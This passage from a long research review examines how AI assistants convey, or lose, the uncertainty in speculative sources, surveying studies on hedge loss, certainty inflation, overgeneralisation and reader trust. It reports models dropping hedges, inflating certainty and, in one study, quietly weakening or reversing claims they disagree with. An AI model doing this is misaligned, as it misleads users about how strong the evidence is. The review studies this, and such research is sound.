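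Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested whether models discount hearsay. For example, a model might estimate the chance that it has rained, given wet ground and people with umbrellas, and then learn of a water-splashing festival nearby. Jhang introduced the new fact either as something the model had learned or with "Someone said that". The second wording moved the estimate less in 13 of 15 setups, including those with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The difference was 2.0 to 8.9 points, compared with an average move of 16.1 to 28.9 points. The discount has no correct size in this test, because the model wasn't told who "someone" was or how they knew.

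In Turkish, verb endings can signal whether a speaker has direct or indirect evidence. *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (2026) tested people and models on these endings while varying how trustworthy the source was. According to Jhang, trustworthiness had a stable effect on people's answers, but its effect on the models' answers was unstable and often in the wrong direction.

How a source says it knows something can also affect how much models trust it. In some versions of the village experiment, the better forecaster credited a marked post in the water, and in others a river spirit. The twenty-week record was identical, but all six models trusted the forecaster roughly 5 to 18 points less about natural causes when the forecaster credited the spirit. The models had only the forecaster's statement about which method was used, though, and Guan gave them no evidence that either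 one worked. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) varies a source's past accuracy separately from whether the source says it made its own observations. There too, the model cannot check the observations.

Zhang and colleagues came closest to varying access. Their observers relied on photographs, logs, documents or recordings that showed either the item's full identifier or only part of it. An observer with a partial identifier might have been looking at the wrong item. Whether the identifier was full or partial changed the models' choices by only about 1 to 15 points. The change was 4.8 points for GPT-6 Sol, which mostly followed past accuracy in that part of the test.

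None of these experiments tests whether models favor a well-informed source over a well-known one. A direct test could have a famous newspaper credit "online reports" for a March launch, while an obscure trade newsletter gives May and describes the shipping schedule its reporter saw. The researchers would then swap the two names and leave the rest of the text unchanged. A model that gives more weight to access would answer May both times, while one that gives more weight to fame would answer with whichever date appeared under the newspaper's name. Judging by the results on popularity, many of the older models would probably follow the name, at least in part, but there is too little evidence to say what the newest ones would do.

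## Whether the sources' uncertainty survives into the text

Sources that aren't in a position to know something often say so. The forum poster in the phone example called March only "likely", and a reader who sees that word knows to be careful. The fourth premise is that assistants drop such words when they write. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which a model rewrites or summarises a single text, so it is fairly easy to see what was left out.

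### How writers mark doubt

English has many ways to mark a claim as uncertain, and each can disappear in its own way. These sentences about the phone are invented:

| Way of marking doubt | In the source | In the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Modal verb | The phone may launch in March. | The phone launches in March. |
| Weak reporting verb | A supplier's schedule suggests March. | A supplier's schedule confirms March. |
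| Attribution | A forum user says it will launch in March. | It will launch in March. |
| Stated probability | I'd put March at 60%. | March is the launch month. |
| Separate caveat | March is the date going round. The maker hasn't confirmed it. | March is the launch date. |

An assistant can easily drop an attribution such as "a forum user says" because the sentence is complete without it. A link after the sentence shows where the claim appeared, but unlike the attribution, it doesn't show how little supports the claim. A caveat in a separate passage can be lost before the model writes anything, if the search system passes on only the passage containing the claim, such as a date.

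An assistant can also keep a hedge but reword it in a way that misleads. If a page says "One blogger thinks the phone will launch in March", the assistant might write "The phone is expected to launch in March." The word "expected" still marks some doubt, so counting hedges would not reveal the change. But the sentence no longer mentions the blogger, and a reader will probably assume that analysts or the whole industry expect the launch. This is more likely when the assistant merges several pages, because one vague phrase saves naming them all. For example, nine copies of a forum post and two guesses based on past launches can easily be summarized as "widely expected".

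Software that looks for particular words misses many hedges. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) describes a program that compares AI-written notes with their sources and flags any doubt the notes leave out. On sentences that experts had annotated, its word lists found 94% of negations, but only 66% of hedges and 49% of attributions. Hedges are harder to list than negations because their wording varies more. Kwon then wrote some unusual hedges and added forty terms to catch them, which raised the share found from 25% to 92%. The expanded lists found only 14% of a second set of unusual hedges, written afterwards.

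The form of a hedge affects how often it survives compression. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) had two Claude models compress eight notes into 25 or 12 words. One note contained a doubtful claim, with its source and status either in brackets or on labelled lines. A model that saw only the compressed text then judged whether the claim still looked doubtful. With Haiku 4.5, the doubt survived 14% of the time in brackets and 30% on labelled lines. With Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 41% and 56%. Padding the bracketed version with extra words didn't help.

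Those limits are far tighter than any on a search answer, and web pages don't usually have labelled lines. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that a model tends to cut asides when space is short, and writers often put their doubts in asides.

### Rewriting a single sentence

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested models on tasks that should leave the meaning alone. They call a change in expressed certainty during such a task *certainty distortion*. If *c* is how certain a text sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change is

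*c*(rewrite) − *c*(original)

and the distortion rate is the share of rewrites for which the change isn't zero. A positive change is certainty inflation, and a negative one is deflation.

Since *c* can't be measured directly from a text, Belem and colleagues compared texts in pairs. They gave GPT-5.4 mini the original and the rewrite without labeling which was which. The model rated each pair on a five-point scale, from one text being clearly more certain to the other being clearly more certain. It rated every pair in both orders, and if it favored a different text when the order was reversed, the pair counted as a tie.

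To check this judge, the researchers had people rate 240 of the pairs and kept the answers of 129 annotators. Agreement among them was low (0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On average, one annotator's ratings correlated at 0.34 with the mean of everyone else's, while the judge's correlated at 0.47. The judge is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a typical reader, but whether a sentence sounds *slightly* surer is partly subjective, and the distortion rate counts slight changes the same as large ones.

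The models rewrote 397 scientific findings, either as a paraphrase or as if for *The New York Times*. They also rewrote 800 sentences from radiology reports, as a paraphrase or in simple language for a patient. The table gives the distortion rate for each task in per cent, then the number of inflated rewrites for each deflated one:

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, for patients | Inflated per deflated, science | Inflated per deflated, radiology |
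|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most models inflated certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they deflated it. The exceptions were GPT-5.4 nano, which was about even on science but lopsided on radiology, and Llama, which was even on science but mostly deflated certainty on radiology. For example, a radiologist listed a chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, and Qwen3 8B's inflated paraphrase stated it as the cause.

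These averages include many sentences that were already confident. Speculation is more like the least certain third, where the bias is stronger. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano made 50% to 75% of the low-certainty scientific findings sound more certain, and 20% to 50% of the high-certainty ones sound less certain. Some of the rise is inevitable, because a very tentative sentence can hardly become more tentative. But a very confident sentence can hardly become more confident either, so this limit can't explain why the models overstated certainty more often than they understated it.

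People do this too. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that journalists inflate about 30% of the scientific findings they cover. Their own judge detected distortion of either kind in 23.9% of the real news sentences that matched their findings, well below the 44% to 75% for the models' news versions. They warn that this isn't a controlled comparison, because the journalists weren't doing the same task and may have had other information and aims.

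### Larger models, repeated rewriting and whole documents

Larger models did better in some families but not all. In the news task, Claude Haiku 4.5 inflated 49.6% of the findings, Sonnet 4.6 40.1% and Opus 4.7 31.7%. Gemini 3.5 Flash inflated 49.9%, about the same as the smaller Gemini.

GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of 46.1% of the findings, slightly more than GPT-5.4 nano did. It inflated the certainty of only 15.1% and deflated about twice as many. On radiology paraphrases, however, it inflated 16.2% and deflated under 3%. The size and direction of these changes don't fit a general rule that models exaggerate. Belem and colleagues didn't test any model from the GPT-6 or Claude 5 series.

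A claim on the web may be rewritten several times before an assistant reads it. Belem and colleagues imitated this by having each model paraphrase its own output five times. Most of the distortion in scientific findings came in the first round, but in radiology sentences it kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had inflated 20% of the radiology sentences after one round and 40% after five, while deflation stayed roughly flat. These sentences had about three times as many expressions of certainty or doubt per hundred words, so more remained to be lost in later rounds. Rumours are also full of such expressions, but nobody has repeated the experiment with them.

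The researchers also tested whole documents, using 500 academic abstracts and the findings sections of 800 radiology reports. They matched each claim in the source with its counterpart in the output, if it had one. The models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims in abstracts and 2% to 5% of the sentences in reports. Those rates are lower than the rates for single sentences, but in the abstracts the models raised certainty 3.1 to 11.3 times as often as they lowered it. Belem and colleagues call these results initial evidence because they checked the matching method on artificial examples, not against human judgements.

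### Doubt in medical notes

Doctors depend on hedges. "Possible pneumonia" may call for another scan, and "pneumonia" for immediate treatment. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, collected 1,200 clinical documents and marked 9,184 places where a phrase shows how sure the writer is about a condition. They sorted the phrases into five levels:

- certainly absent ("no evidence of")
- probably present ("likely", "suspicious for")
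- possibly present ("may", "cannot exclude")
- undetermined ("unclear", "equivocal")
- only under investigation ("rule out", or just a question mark).

Three models then summarised the documents for the next clinician or rewrote them for patients. Du and colleagues first measured how often a condition was still in the text at all. Among those that were, they measured how often the model kept the original level, removed the doubt and stated the condition outright, moved part of the way towards certainty, or added doubt. These are the percentages when the prompt didn't mention uncertainty:

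| Model and task | Condition still mentioned | Level kept | Stated outright | Partly surer | Less sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, summary | 55.3 | 43.3 | 41.9 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, summary | 50.0 | 45.6 | 38.1 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, summary | 53.4 | 44.4 | 37.9 | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, for patients | 32.8 | 33.6 | 45.0 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, for patients | 46.5 | 39.0 | 42.7 | 4.2 | 1.5 |
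| gpt-oss-120b, for patients | 48.1 | 37.8 | 42.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 |

The summaries kept the right level for 43% to 46% of the conditions they mentioned. When they got it wrong, they rarely slipped from "possible" to "probable". They nearly always dropped the doubt altogether. The versions for patients were worse, even though patients are the readers least able to notice. (Telling the models to preserve hedges helped, but it left plenty of errors.)

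More than a third of the marked phrases are confident denials such as "no evidence of", so the retention rate doesn't measure hedges alone. The researchers labelled the phrases with a program, and two reviewers judged its output correct 82% of the time. If the scoring detected doubt only through the 91 phrases on their list, it would also have counted some unusually worded hedges as outright statements, which is the problem Kwon ran into. Even so, such errors can't easily explain the wide gap between the roughly 40% stated outright and the 2% made less sure.

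The rates are also much higher than the 20% inflation that Belem and colleagues found when Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences. This makes sense because a summary, unlike a paraphrase, has to leave things out, and only half of the sentences in the radiology study were chosen because they expressed certainty or doubt.

Gemini 2.5 Flash could usually recognise the hedges it was dropping. When Du and colleagues showed it 500 short extracts and asked how certain each was, it chose the correct level out of five 78% of the time. It was weakest on "possible", the level closest to ordinary speculation. Models also recognised shared sources and track records better than they used that information.

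Ordinary quality checks can miss the change. All of these outputs scored around 82% on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, however well they had kept the doubt. A citation check may also miss it, because the cited page is about the right subject. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) treats overstating a relevant source as a separate error from citing an irrelevant one. Its test items pair a claim that the cited passage supports with a stronger version, and annotators must ignore whether the stronger version is true. By that standard, "It launches in March" overstates a page where March is only a guess, even if the phone does come out then.

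### Spoken doubt

Much speculation is informal. A forum poster is more likely to write "no idea, but feels like March to me" than "a March launch appears probable", and the language in podcasts and videos is even more casual. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026) looks at what happens to this kind of hedge in 74 long Japanese YouTube videos about health.

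In summaries by Qwen2 7B, a small 2024 model, conversational hedges such as "kind of" and "I feel that" fell from about 4.6 per hundred words to 0.9. Formal hedges such as "it is considered that" increased, but by much less. Conversational hedges also became rarer when a retrieval system selected passages from transcripts, so some doubt can be lost before the answering model receives the text.

A second small model then classified each video as reliable or unreliable. Of the 64 videos that the researchers had labelled false or misleading, it classified 1 as reliable when given the full transcript, 14 when given retrieved passages and 32 when given a summary. Wake and colleagues think this happened because the summaries lost many signs of an informal, emotional speaker and sounded like tidy explanations. They don't attribute it to inflated certainty, because words expressing certainty also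 became rarer in the summaries.

The summaries seem to have made all the videos look more respectable, including the reliable ones. The model wrongly rejected 6 of the 10 reliable videos when it was given full transcripts, but only 2 when it was given summaries. With so few reliable videos, and one author doing all the labelling, the exact numbers don't mean much. But a forum post could easily gain authority in the same way, just because an assistant rewrote it in its usual prose.

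### Claims that grow broader

A summary can also overstate its source while keeping every "may" and "suggests". If a phone maker launched its last three models in March, a summary might turn this into "the maker launches its phones in March". The original had no hedge to remove, but a claim about three phones now covers all of the maker's phones, including the next one.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 summaries by ten models for three kinds of broadening:

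- A result about particular people becomes a result about a whole category. A trial found that a diabetes drug at two doses beat a placebo over 26 weeks in a certain group of young patients. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes.
- A past result becomes a present fact, as when coffee "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats and the summary has it that coffee "does not" increase them.
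- A description becomes advice. One paper supported the use of the Mediterranean diet, and the summary recommended considering it as a preferred approach.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one broad conclusion of this sort. When asked simply to summarise them, Llama 3.3 70B produced such conclusions in 89 summaries, ChatGPT-4o in 65, DeepSeek in 46 and ChatGPT-4.5 in 41. The Claude models' counts were closer to that of the abstracts, at 19 for Claude 2, 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the differences weren't statistically significant. The researchers collected the newer models' summaries in March 2025, so all of these models are now old.

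Most models did worse when the prompt told them not to introduce any inaccuracies. ChatGPT-4o's count rose from 65 to 80 and DeepSeek's from 46 to 87, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries of full articles by ChatGPT, DeepSeek and GPT-4 Turbo with summaries medical experts had written for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. Writers in a university press office might have done worse than the experts.

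Peters and Chin-Yee measure how far a summary goes beyond its source, but they point out that not every broad conclusion is wrong. Scientists generalise for good reasons, a change of tense is often harmless, and sometimes the evidence would have justified the broader claim. The evidence rarely justifies going beyond a speculative source, because the source has already gone as far as its evidence allows, or further.

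### Why rewrites sound surer

Genre is one likely cause. Science journalism tends to present results confidently, and models are trained on a great deal of it. In the news task, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite switched to openings like "Scientists have" and verbs like "discovered". GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the original "We find", and its distortion rose much less between paraphrase and news. An assistant told to write in a journalistic tone, as in the template described earlier, might make the same changes. But genre can't be the only cause, because the models still distorted 37.5% to 64% of the findings in plain paraphrases, which don't call for a news style.

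Another explanation is that training rewards decisiveness. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's preferences between answers, and people may prefer the answer that sounds sure. Belem and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models began to favour words that strengthen certainty after this kind of training, and people's recorded preferences went against expressions of doubt. But that study tested question answering, so it doesn't show that preference training causes inflation in rewrites. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest the same mechanism and note that ChatGPT-4.5, then a research preview, overgeneralised less than most of the finished products, although a single model is very weak evidence.

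A third idea is that models strengthen claims they already agree with. Belem and colleagues asked models whether they agreed with each scientific finding and compared the answers with the changes in certainty. They found no meaningful relationship (a correlation of about −0.1).

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. One document in each pair had a claim that models accept, and the other had its opposite. Every model they tested summarised the documents with the opposite claim less faithfully. The gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points and was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some summaries weakened "confirmed" to "claims", some added words like "debunked", and some reversed the claim without telling the reader.

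The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different kinds of claims. Zahraei and colleagues used claims that models firmly reject, many of them false or offensive, while the other study used real scientific findings, few of which a model would strongly disbelieve. Disbelief also mostly made models weaken or twist claims, which doesn't explain why they would inflate them. On subjects where models have no firm belief, such as moral or political questions, at least 86.6% of the summaries were faithful under a plain prompt. An unannounced launch date is surely closer to those subjects.

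Zahraei and colleagues measured the gap across the training stages of several open models. For the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3, it grew from 4.2 to 31.2 points during preference training, so this stage can change how a model reports a source. It is still unclear whether it also makes models sound surer about claims they aren't biased for or against.

Pressure to be brief probably plays a part too, since hedges are easy to cut, but Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites didn't fully explain the inflation in their tests. Random variation in wording isn't the whole explanation either. When they set the models to always choose the most probable next word, distortion increased, mostly through more inflation. Peters and Chin-Yee found that overgeneralising, by contrast, was much less common at the least random setting, so the two problems may have partly different causes.

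### From one text to many pages

An assistant that searches the web reads many pages that differ in how sure they sound, and it has to settle on one tone for its answer. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) comes closest to testing this. It gave twelve models five pages about an invented fact, such as the founding date of a town. All the pages ultimately depended on one weak source, for example an anonymous forum post whose writer admitted to guessing. The other pages repeated the claim without expressing any doubt. Another model then judged whether each answer presented the claim as established.

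GPT-4o mini accepted the weakly sourced claim in 96 of the 100 cases, GPT-4o in 72, GPT-4.1 in 62 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29. Among the newer or stronger models, OpenAI's o3 did so in 5 cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2, and GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 in none. These five still accepted 79% to 100% of similar claims that had independent records behind them, so they weren't simply doubting everything. GPT-5.5's result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers used that model to decide which cases had a weak enough origin to include.

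This is good evidence that a strong model can give one admission of doubt more weight than four pages that state the claim confidently, provided it sees the admission. In another version, Jiao and colleagues wrote every page in the same neutral style, so that only the links between pages showed that they shared an origin. Claude Haiku and Sonnet then presented most of the shared-origin claims as established. In the earlier version, they had been responding to the doubt stated in the original source. In a real search, the original post may rank too low to appear, and the model then won't see the doubt it expressed.

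Doubt can also get lost between the parts of a system. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly about the sources, it correctly marked 97 of the 100 weak cases. But when the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of the 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching the mark reduced that to 3. Systems that store notes for later can have the same weakness. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), an earlier paper by Kwon, tested two memory products that condense what they store. Both turned a hedged remark into a stated fact every time, while a store that kept the original wording never did.

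In FACTWASH, Kwon gives an example from a real product, mem0. The source began "Rumor has it" and reported that Alice had gained administrator access. The stored note left out that this was a rumour and added an approximate date for a promotion. Of the bad notes Kwon examined, 11 of 20 from conversations written to contain hearsay were bad because they had lost doubt, attribution or something similar. The same was true of only 2 of 29 from business emails, where the main problem was invented claims. The samples are small, but they suggest that a test's results depend heavily on how much hearsay its texts contain.

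When sources openly disagree, the outcome is harder to predict. According to *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), summaries of conflicting views depend heavily on the model and the prompt when the model has to reconcile the views while writing. The sources can also be one-sided as a group. *Generics in science communication* (2026) points out that studies that find nothing often go unpublished. Experts who summarise research learn to correct for this, but a language model may not. Rumours have a similar imbalance, because people who don't know when a phone will be released rarely write articles saying so.

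None of these experiments gave a model a dozen pages with different degrees of doubt and compared how sure the answer sounded with how sure each page sounded. It also isn't obvious what the answer should be compared with. If most of the copies in the phone example already left out the forum poster's "likely", a judge that compared "It launches in March" with those copies would find no distortion.

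## What confidence an answer built on speculation should express

An assistant that kept every hedge it read could still mislead its user, because the pages may express more or less confidence than the evidence justifies. An answer can meet three standards. It is *faithful* if it expresses as much confidence as its sources do. It is *honest* if it matches the model's own confidence, which researchers usually estimate by asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. It is *warranted* if it expresses the probability that the evidence supports when weighed correctly.

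### When the standards disagree

Suppose five strangers see a car drive off, and each says it was probably a Volvo. If each is right 65% of the time and their errors are unrelated, their five reports raise the probability that it was a Volvo from 50% to about 96%. An assistant that repeated their wording would still answer "probably", but the combined evidence warrants "almost certainly", even though none of the five would go that far.

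When several sources copy the same guess and present it as fact, an answer that repeats it just as firmly is too strong. If nine sites state a date as fact but all took it from one forum guess, such an answer will state it as fact too, though the nine pages together are little better evidence than the guess alone.

A model's memory may also be right when the pages it retrieves are wrong. For example, every page a search returns might contain the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, when the model learned in training that it isn't. Repeating the claim would then be dishonest, even though it would be faithful to the sources. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, train models on cases like this. They sort questions by whether the model can answer from memory and whether the retrieved pages contain the answer. When only the memory is right, they train the model to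 answer from it, and they penalize both the pages' mistake and "I don't know". When neither has the answer, they prefer "I don't know" and penalize even the correct answer, because the model could only have reached it by luck. In real use, nobody has labelled whether the memory or the pages are right, and the memory may be out of date.

Honesty doesn't guarantee a warranted answer either. A model that counts copies of a guess as confirmation may become nearly certain of it. If the model then writes "almost certainly", it is reporting its confidence accurately, but the copies don't justify that confidence.

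In the phone example, suppose most of the copies dropped the forum poster's "likely", and the model counted all eleven March pages separately. The three standards would then give these answers:

| Standard | Answer |
|---|---|
| Faithful | Most sites say the phone will launch in March. The maker says it hasn't set a date. |
| Honest | The phone will almost certainly launch in March. |
| Warranted | The maker hasn't set a date. The March rumour comes from one forum post that other sites repeated, though it fits the maker's past launches. I'd put the chance at a little under half. |

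Someone who asks when the phone will launch wants to know about the phone, so the assistant should answer with as much confidence as the evidence warrants. Faithfulness to the source is the right standard when the user asks what a particular page says. The answer should be honest in both cases, but an honest answer about the launch can still express too much or too little confidence if the model weighs the evidence badly.

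Researchers have mostly measured faithfulness and honesty, probably because they are easier to measure than warranted confidence. Belem and colleagues could score faithfulness without knowing whether the claims were true. To score a single answer for warranted confidence, someone has to know how the reports depend on each other, as Shao and colleagues did by generating the reports themselves. Otherwise, researchers have to wait until many such claims have proved true or false and then check calibration. But an assistant can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell a real leak from a guess, for example by giving every rumoured launch month a 40% chance when 40% of them prove right.

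### The case against hedging

An assistant that put "may" in every sentence would rarely be proved wrong, but its readers couldn't tell a rumoured launch date from a screen size that the maker has published. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites an earlier study in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept an AI's answers, but no more accurate. This is a strong objection to hedging everything, but a much weaker one to hedging the launch date and stating the screen size plainly.

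Another complaint is that attribution leaves readers to check the sources themselves, which few do. This is a problem when the attribution is vague. "Reports suggest March" is true however poor the reports are, and it doesn't identify who reported what. "One forum post, repeated by nine sites" gives readers most of what they would have learned by checking. Some decisions should still be left to the reader, such as whether a date this shaky is worth waiting for.

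A percentage avoids vagueness but hides what it rests on. Shin and colleagues point out that a single confidence score can't separate a lack of knowledge from a question that is open by nature. They build on a method in which the model estimates an amount of evidence for each possible answer. If there are *K* possible answers and *e* is the evidence for one of them, then

probability of that answer = (*e* + 1) / (total evidence + *K*)

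uncertainty = *K* / (total evidence + *K*)

With two possible answers and no evidence, each answer has a probability of 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1. With 50 units of evidence for each, the probabilities are still 0.5, but the uncertainty is only 0.02. A reader who is told only "50%" can't tell which case applies, but one good new report should change the estimate a lot in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

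People easily confuse the strength of the evidence for an effect with the size of the effect. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, recall the alarm in 2015 when the International Agency for Research on Cancer put processed meat in its top category of carcinogens. The category meant that processed meat can cause cancer, but didn't indicate how much eating it raises the risk.

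Readers also disagree about what a confidence figure means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users, all under 30, and showed them designs with labels such as "85%". Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already double-checked, "so I wouldn't need to do that". The sample is too small to show how common each reading is, but anyone who takes 85% to mean that the answer has already been checked will trust it too much.

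Words might convey both the probability and its basis, but models aren't good at choosing them. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave nine models, most of them small but including GPT-5.4, simulated predictions of events such as floods. The models chose one phrase for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another for how certain the prediction was. They usually chose the same phrase when given the same prediction again, but their phrases often didn't rank predictions in the same order as the numbers. They did considerably worse on certainty than on likelihood. The test may have been harsh on certainty, because it marked models down for leaving any of the seven phrases unused even though its least certain predictions were still fairly precise, with a standard deviation of at most about 7 percentage points.

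An answer can still give a number, as long as it also gives the reason for it. "A little under half, going mainly by past launches" is short, and the reader can tell from it that nobody has inside information.

### Whether a model's hedges match its own confidence

Selective hedging helps only if a model's hedges reflect its confidence. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 11 sets of questions. They told the models to hedge when uncertain. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they asked it the same question several more times and took the share of new answers that didn't contradict the sentence. If three out of ten new answers contradicted it, the model's confidence was 0.7.

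They then averaged these scores over all the sentences with a given hedge, such as "probably", to find what the hedge meant for that model. This test is lenient because a model could use "perhaps" when it was nearly sure and still pass, as long as it always did so.

The average confidence associated with a hedge differed from the model's actual confidence by 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same set, depending on the model, and by 0.12 to 0.29 on questions from a different set. For GPT-5, the error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors (0.08 and 0.12), but this may be partly because its hedges all stood for nearly the same level of confidence, which makes the average a safe prediction.

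Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from one set of questions to another, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B, though it held steady for the smaller Qwen3 1.7B. So readers can learn something from whether a model hedges, but often not from its choice between "possibly" and "probably".

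Asking for a numerical confidence rating instead may not help. In earlier research that Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite, models rated their confidence in their own explanations at 94% on average, regardless of how good the explanations were.

Liu and Cohan didn't test answers written from a web search, where their measure of confidence would have a weakness. An assistant that reads the same eleven March pages every time will probably say March every time. By this measure it would be very confident, and an unhedged answer would count as honest.

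### How readers respond to doubt and confidence

The fifth premise is that readers adopt the confidence an answer expresses. Research on this is recent. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) warned that models' failure to convey uncertainty could lead people to rely on wrong answers. The same year, Kim, Liao and colleagues tested a remedy in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*. Wu and colleagues report that, in this study, doubt expressed in the first person made people less likely to rely on an AI's mistakes. Warren and colleagues add that the effect depended heavily on the phrasing.

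In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 US participants used only a model's explanation to estimate the chance that its answer was correct. The answers came from three models that are now old, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they saw the default explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The overestimate comes partly from the questions, which the researchers had picked to cover the full range of model confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% of them right, fewer than a reader would reasonably expect.

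Steyvers and colleagues then calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, and began the explanation with wording that matched that confidence. People overestimated the models' accuracy less and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is the best support for selective hedging, but the researchers used the model's internal probabilities. Liu and Cohan found that the model's own wording is a less reliable guide.

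In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, plain answers moved people 15.6 points towards the AI's position on a 100-point scale. Emphatic answers moved them 13.2 points and hedged answers 10.6, so hedging removed only about a third of a plain answer's effect. In the phone example, suppose a reader who knows the maker's past launches gives March a 40% chance and then moves by those averages. A plain "It launches in March" would take them to about 56%, and a hedged version to about 51%. The evidence warrants 44%, so both answers would leave the reader too confident.

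That is only a rough illustration, because the averages come from other kinds of claims. Nearly all the participants had at least moderate trust in AI, so a more sceptical public might change their views less. But participants with weak initial views changed them more, and few people have firm views about a launch date.

The largest experiment found much smaller effects. In June 2025, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 US chatbot users one screenshot each of an answer about plant care, physics or medicine. Some answers were wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. Most answers signalled high or low confidence with a label, a percentage or a phrase such as "Plant experts agree". On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62, and the type of signal made no significant difference. The gap between right and wrong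 answers was about as small (3.78 against 3.63).

The participants saw only one answer and had no stake in it, which may have weakened the effect. Once they learned whether the answer was right, the type of sign no longer affected their trust. A reader of a launch rumour has to wait months to learn whether it is true.

The premise as worded is still too strong, since readers shift their beliefs only part of the way towards a confident answer. But when the evidence is as weak as a forum post, even a partial shift can leave them more confident than they should be.

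All these experiments measured belief within minutes. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes a longer process in which someone takes a belief from an AI, acts on it and keeps it. A reader might put off buying a phone and still expect the new one in March long after forgetting where the date came from. Belem and colleagues cite this paper alongside Wu's work as evidence that confident answers change beliefs more, but the paper by Guingrich and colleagues is conceptual and includes no experiment.

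### How readers respond to explanations and links

An assistant that searches the web usually gives an explanation and some links. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested both with 308 US participants and a fictional AI called Theta. The questions were hard ones with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta was right half the time. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta, and how confident they were in their own answer when Theta was wrong:

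| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right (%) | Agreed when Theta was wrong (%) | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | 5.47 |
| Links | 73.4 | 68.2 | 5.43 |
| Both | 79.9 | 76.9 | 5.61 |

Explanations made people agree more with Theta's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Links alone made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, but raised their confidence in both cases. When an answer had an explanation and links, as a typical search answer does, people agreed with wrong answers almost as often as with right ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the false answers were unusually tempting.

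This result seems more encouraging about links than the finding by Ding and colleagues that even random citations raised trust. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes the same disagreement in earlier research. One likely reason is that Kim and colleagues took their links from Perplexity and found that the pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so people could use them to spot Theta's mistakes. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but opened none. Participants chose whether to click, so some of that gap may be because more careful people were more likely to open links.

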